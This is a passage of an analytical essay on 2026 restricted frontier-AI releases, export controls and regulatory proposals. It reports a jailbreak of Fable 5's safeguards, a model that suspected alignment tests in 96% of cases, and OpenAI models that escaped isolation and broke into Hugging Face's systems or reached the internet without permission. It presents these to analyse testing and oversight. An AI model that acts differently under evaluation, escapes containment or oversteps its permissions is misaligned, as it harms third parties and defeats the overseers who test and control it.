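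The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase when it announced the classifier, but the extra flags could easily affect far more people than the jailbreak did. If one coding request in 100,000 used the technique, and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless request in 200, then out of a million requests it would stop about 10 attempts to misuse the model and about 5,000 pieces of ordinary work. Each mistake does little harm, because Opus 4.8 answers instead. Whether stopping 10 attempts justifies 5,000 slightly worse answers depends on how much harm the attempts could do, which is very little if Anthropic is right about the weaker models.

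Access returned in two steps. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30, it withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his notice, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but did not say how large those risks had been or how much they had fallen.

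The suspension resembled Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023. Both were short, and both affected a product that the company could change and was eager to restore. But Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had published its demands, while in June 2026 the public had only press reports. According to some of these, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which Herrera and Nolan note many security experts consider impossible with current methods. The government evidently accepted less, since a filter against one technique was enough to end the ban.

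Anthropic and several Glasswing partners have since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale might have helped the two sides in the June dispute decide which tests to run first, but it would not have ended the dispute, because they disagreed about what the jailbreak could do.

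### What the suspension cost and prevented

Anthropic had described Fable 5 as a product for hundreds of millions of people. All of its users lost access for 18 days, though they could use Opus 4.8 or other companies' models instead. The defenders who relied on Mythos 5 may have lost more. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, most of which Mythos 5 was never meant to have, so it was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from an American power company. The order still cut off such users because it covered both models and Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

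The suspension also showed customers that they can lose access to a frontier model in an evening, for reasons that have nothing to do with them. A careful hospital or bank will now want a second supplier ready to take over. That is sensible, but it costs money, and the expense will outlast the suspension.

How much the ban prevented depends on which account of the jailbreak is right. If the public had access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, the 18-day ban could have prevented serious attacks, but if weaker models could do the same things, it prevented almost nothing. Officials could not be sure which was true on June 12, and a short pause while they found out was defensible. Steel's principle would still favour the least disruptive precaution that was adequate. One option was to send every request that looked at all like security work to Opus 4.8 for a few days, which would have annoyed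 many programmers but left Mythos 5 available for everything else.

Little of what people learned from the episode required a ban. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while Fable 5 was on sale. Anthropic could have compared the model with weaker ones, and CAISI could have tested its safeguards, while customers kept using it. The suspension did improve cooperation, because it made both sides work faster and led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. But doing the same testing before June 9 would have been much less disruptive.

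### GPT-5.6 and a request from the White House

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, at first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. A source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability.

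The preview began on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed customers and the government responded to the names. OpenAI describes its participation as voluntary, and it had been talking to the administration since before the order against Anthropic. But the request was harder to refuse because Anthropic had lost its best models two weeks earlier. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route in the president's June executive order.

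Sol was the most capable of the three models in the series. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack without help, so it fell short of the level OpenAI calls critical. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of one chip running for 80 years. All of these claims come from OpenAI.

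OpenAI's safeguards could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and they would sometimes interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether ordinary users could still finish their work without too many blocks and delays.

A preview for trusted partners is much better suited to the second question, because false alarms are frequent enough to count within days and a company whose security team keeps getting blocked will complain. But if the partners did mostly security work, they would trigger the safeguards far more often than the public would, and OpenAI might loosen the safeguards too much. As in other trials with honest users, evidence about misuse had to come from tests by hired attackers, which OpenAI planned to continue during the preview.

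OpenAI released all three models to the public on July 9. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* reports that the Commerce Department approved the release in coordination with the White House. According to the technology website Noqta, CAISI ran further tests during the preview, on subjects including hacking, biology and destructive actions, and met OpenAI's engineers. A list of subjects does not show what the tests found or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. The most useful evidence would be the share of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked on June 26 and on July 9, and the number of new jailbreaks that testers found in between. If the share stayed the same and testers found no new jailbreaks, the public's 13-day wait added little reassurance.

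The wait was only 13 days, and for most people the loss was the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI objected that government approval of this kind keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders, and should not become normal. Holding back Terra, the mid-range model, may have been the clearest waste. OpenAI described it as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so customers kept paying twice as much for similar performance during the preview. But OpenAI also reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three models, so the government had some reason to include Terra.

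GPT-5.6 is also evidence that a restricted release may keep an ability scarce only briefly. On June 26, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with it on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing only about a third as much text. Anthropic had predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, but OpenAI had caught up, at least on this test, before the end of the month. Defenders who had planned on a six-month head start had much less time.

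### One model at two levels of access

By November, Anthropic had turned the spring's emergency arrangement into an ordinary product range. It had updated Fable and Mythos once, on September 1, when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available and Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted users. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which again share the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic checks who they are before giving them access.

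The safeguards seem to have little effect on performance outside the areas they are meant to cover. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The page gives only Mythos's scores for hacking and protein design, so readers cannot see how much ability the safeguards remove in those areas. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that classifiers had stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tests, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

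This arrangement avoids most of the harm of delay that comes with withholding a model. A company that wants help with its accounts does not have to wait for Anthropic to solve the problem of hacking. The arrangement also lets Anthropic run something like a permanent supervised trial of the dangerous abilities, with known users and, by default, 30 days of stored data. In terms of the earlier models, the limit on use applies only to the risky part of the system.

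The arrangement depends on two barriers, and both have already failed in a small way. One is the vetting. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. With that many users, some will lose a password or sell their access, as the leak of Mythos Preview suggests. Since October 6, Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three tiers of access for different kinds of work, so a single leak need not expose everything. Vetting also favours large organizations. A small hospital with one computer technician may be a more attractive target than a bank, and less able to fill in the application.

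The other barrier is the classifiers. Under the Glasswing arrangement, a member of the public who wanted Mythos Preview's abilities had to get hold of the model. With Fable 5.2, that person already has the model and only has to get past the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

The safeguards also have to cover more models every few months. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on one of Anthropic's hacking tests, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On October 6, Anthropic was already offering vetted users a less restricted Opus 5.5, five weeks after it had released Mythos 5.1, which it considered too dangerous for the public. The ordinary version of Opus 5.5 is on general sale, so whether the public can use those abilities now depends entirely on how well the safeguards work.

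If they fail badly, Anthropic can at least act fast. In June it switched off both models within five hours of receiving the government's letter. Switching off a model would stop new misuse through Anthropic's own service once somebody had noticed the problem, but it would not close the flaws that attackers had already found with the model's help. Maintainers who take two weeks to patch a serious flaw would still be repairing those long after the model was offline.

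## What should decide the next frontier release

Companies and officials improvised the restricted releases of 2026. By December there were four main positions on what should replace this approach: a legal ban, a compulsory delay with a government power to block a release, a voluntary period of government testing, and broad release as the default.

### From a ban to broad release

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason objects that the ban would cover AI already in use. If so, supporters have to justify taking away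 tools that many people rely on, which is much harder than justifying a ban on something nobody has built. In November, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

Some critics of the industry want it to stop completely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not remove the danger, because the driver still doesn't know where the edge is. The case for stopping would be weaker if a slower driver could see further or send someone ahead on foot.

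Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, as it would be in a roll of the dice, because careful training and testing can reduce it. Taleb and colleagues' calculation of near-certain ruin depends on that chance staying fixed.

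Amodei instead proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or let staff use one, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

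The waiting period would stop a developer from using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one until the period ended. It is therefore a speed limit, though a cruder one than Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because theirs changes with the regulator's evidence. The waiting period would not in itself keep a finished model off the market, which only the power to block could do.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

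The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 is much less demanding. It told agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before wider release. If officials dislike what they find and the company still wants to release the model, officials may use powers meant for something else, as they did with export controls ten days after the signing. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who calls the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Other critics point out that a company has no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal, so officials could favour one developer over another.

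On June 10, Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the government in effect blocked two of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic could object without contradicting itself because it was complaining about the evidence and the process. After the suspension, it asked for laws that apply equally to every frontier developer. Still, a company may find it easier to support such a power in general than to accept a particular decision.

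In June, OpenAI argued for broad release and warned against making government-controlled access the long-term default. It accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as the best route to general release within weeks, and wanted a repeatable process for later models. It objected mainly to the limits on who could use the model during the preview, not to government testing itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Officials who clear customers one by one will probably clear large, familiar companies first, and a small security firm could wait much longer.

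According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", an accusation that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competition. The company's motives had drawn suspicion before. Scientific American noted that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

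This is partly right. A rule against models too capable for their safeguards would most hurt a company about to catch up, while the leader's existing model stayed on sale. But the rule would also bind Anthropic, and it would exempt start-ups far behind the frontier. Anthropic's motives are also poor evidence of whether the rule is good. More useful questions are who sets the thresholds and whether a newcomer with a safe model could pass as quickly as Anthropic.

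### What carries over from hospitals and schools

A company that hosts a frontier model can withdraw it about as fast as a hospital can switch off an AI scribe. A limited release of a hosted model can therefore be a real trial, because the developer can still act on a bad result.

Published weights, by contrast, are hard to recall. Suppose 100,000 people download a model and 99.9% of them delete it when the developer asks. That leaves 100 copies, and anyone who has one can make more. The people who keep their copies probably include those with the most harmful plans for the model. Websites can remove the files and governments can ban possession, but nobody can search every hard disk for the remaining copies.

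A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can host the model first and learn from several months of use. However, that would show how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, and people who download the weights can remove those safeguards. Testers would have to attack a version without safeguards to find out how the model could behave once its weights are published.

A developer can also lose control of a hosted model if someone steals the weights. According to Parekh, this risk was one reason Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay.

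Capping the number of users limits harm less for a frontier model than for a scribe, because a single user of a frontier model could use it to attack anyone. The developer therefore also has to limit what the model will do for each user and watch for attempts to get around those limits.

A pause on frontier releases also needs a clear exit condition. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers for misuse improve. "Improve" is too vague, because a company can meet that condition with a trivial change or refuse for years to consider it met. A better condition would set the minimum share of attacks that the classifiers must block and the maximum share of harmless requests they may block by mistake. Outsiders could then tell whether Anthropic had ended the pause because its safeguards were ready or because a rival had released something.

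### When a model suspects a test

Testers cannot assume that a frontier model behaves the same way outside tests, whereas doctors who check an AI scribe's notes can assume that it makes the same errors when nobody checks. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

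This does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicions. But if it might have, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test situations where it could. By the rule of three, that would normally rule out harmful behaviour in more than about 0.3% of such situations. If the model suspected nothing in only 40 of them, and only those count, the limit rises to about 7%. Even those 40 may mislead, because a model is perhaps least suspicious where little is at stake.

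It would help to know how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so in 96% of real tasks too, the tests resemble real use and most of the 1,000 cases count after all. The concern is a model that is often suspicious in tests but seldom in real work. Training a model not to mention its suspicions would be a bad remedy, because testers would lose the warning without knowing whether the problem had gone.

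A better remedy is to make tests more like real use. AI Brief (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June. OpenAI used about 1.3 million real conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how its models would behave after release. OpenAI reports that the method made models less likely to recognize a test and that its predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the predicted rate of some bad behaviour is 1 in 10,000 conversations, there is roughly an even chance that the true rate lies between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 6,700.

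Estimates from old conversations are precise enough to be useful for common problems. But those conversations come from people who were using older models, so they will contain few examples of what users do once a model has a new ability. A staged release is the closest thing to a test that a model cannot recognize, because real users are doing real work. This gives limited use an advantage over longer laboratory testing, as long as the developer monitors that use and people can survive the first serious failure.

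### The most optimistic developer

When several developers have similar models, the one least worried about the danger can decide for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

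Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would be a mistake, and that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

If ten developers independently decide whether to release a system, and each is right nine times in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is wrong, even if none is reckless.

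The 41% figure is too high if the developers tend to make the same mistake. If they all rely on one test and misread it in the same way, the chance is only 10%. The 41% figure is too low if competition makes each developer more willing to believe its own model is safe, which seems at least as likely.

If a regulator independently catches nine in ten of the mistaken releases, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 41% to about 5%. This is the best argument for giving someone outside the companies the power to block a release. But a second veto also makes it more likely that a safe model is held back. If the developer and the regulator each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the chance that it is held back rises from 10% to 19%. Every further body with a veto would raise that chance again.

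Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also think that a person in this position should give weight to the others' conclusions. Suppose a release has an even chance of being a mistake, and each of the five developers judges correctly nine times in ten. If one thinks the release is safe and the other four think it is dangerous, the odds are 729 to 1 that the four are right. In reality, a developer seldom knows why its rivals are holding back. They may have found a danger, or they may only be short of computing power. Sharing test results would make the reason easier to identify.

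OpenAI has shown some interest in acting with its rivals. At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, goes further by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that it has not said where the limit is or how to pass the check.

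The proposal also includes no government role or enforcement, as Parekh's second *AI* post (2026) notes. That is a serious weakness, because the most optimistic developer is also the most likely to conclude that its safeguards are adequate. Shared limits would reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals, but someone other than the developer would have to judge whether it had met them.

### The decision before the release

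A frontier model can harm people outside the company developing it before anyone has decided whether to release it. In 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of some of its models with reduced safeguards. According to *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and it had not agreed to take part in a trial.

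OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites this incident as one of two recent signs of growing risk. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability OpenAI calls critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

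On September 20, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence can make a model both more useful and more dangerous, because an agent that keeps looking for ways to finish a task will sometimes find one that nobody has permitted.

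OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition nobody outside the company could check. Its later description of the safeguards is more specific. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Monitoring is more important than the cutoff, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order and hardly matter if a problem has gone unnoticed for a day.

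A model at OpenAI must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A review only before release would come late, because employees may by then have been using the model for weeks on systems that contain the company's code, and it may already have helped to build its successor.

OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, offers only initial guidelines. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody expected. A safety case can still be useful if it makes the developer write down its assumptions. If a company had written "the model cannot reach the internet",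 for example, its staff would at least have known what to test.

The quality of these reviews depends on the people who decide on them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders, who also want to sell the model, may accept or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees this process. Outside assessors could provide some independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models and monitoring from inside the company. How much they add will depend on whether they can publish findings that embarrass OpenAI.

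A law that applied only to releases would not have helped Hugging Face. The executive order's 30 days of early access also come late, just before wider release. Amodei's proposal and a ban on development both cover training and staff use. But at the start of training there is no model to test, so a reviewer can judge how well the company would contain a dangerous model, but not whether this one will be dangerous.

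### When each position would be right

The best choice for a given model depends largely on how much damage it could do before anyone stopped it, how likely a delay or a limited release is to reveal the danger, and what rivals do in the meantime. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

Suppose a new model is worth 1 unit a day to the public. Let $p$ be the probability that it has a serious danger nobody has found, $q$ the chance that waiting reveals it in time, and $D$ the damage it would otherwise do. A wait of $T$ days is worthwhile if

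$$p \times q \times D > T.$$

Let $p$ be 5%. The damage is 10,000 if the developer publishes the weights, but only 2,000 if it hosts the model, because it can withdraw a hosted model. Each month of testing costs 30. The first month has a 40% chance of revealing the danger, and a second raises this to 50%. For the hosted model, the first month reduces expected damage by 40 and the second by only another 10. For published weights, the reductions are 200 and 50. The developer should therefore test for one month before hosting the model, and for at least two before publishing the weights.

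An arrangement like the executive order would be about right for the hosted model if the tests are good and developers cooperate. If the model adds little to what people can already do, broad release is better. For example, if the damage were 1,000 instead of 2,000, the first month would save 20 and still cost 30. OpenAI's objection to restricted access is strongest for models that add little.

Suppose a rival is about to sell a similar hosted model, which would cause 80% of the damage anyway. One developer's month of waiting then saves only 8 instead of 40. The rival would also supply 80% of the benefit, so the public would lose 6 instead of 30, and the wait would still be barely worthwhile. But the developer would lose a month of sales, probably to the rival. Few companies will accept that for long, which is the main reason to prefer a compulsory wait to a voluntary one. If the law makes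 both companies wait, the public gets the full saving.

Whether to spend the month on testing or on a limited release depends on the danger. A few hundred honest customers could well reveal that an agent ignores its instructions, particularly if it behaves better in tests than in real use. For dangers that only hired attackers would look for, such as help with making a biological weapon, a limited release adds risk without adding much evidence.

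If nothing short of full release could reveal the danger, $q$ is zero and any delay is a waste. The developer must then either release the model or never release it. Suppose a better model will replace it after 200 days. Hosting the model would bring a benefit of 200 against an expected loss of 100, so the developer should host it. Publishing the weights would bring an expected loss of 500, so the developer should never publish them.

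A ban on superintelligence would be right if hosting a system gave its developer no more control than publishing its weights. A system that could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there would be as hard to recall as published weights. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this less far-fetched, although getting into another company's systems falls far short of surviving there. The ban would also have to bind developers in other countries. In Parekh's summary, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so an American ban that China did not join might delay superintelligence by less than a year.
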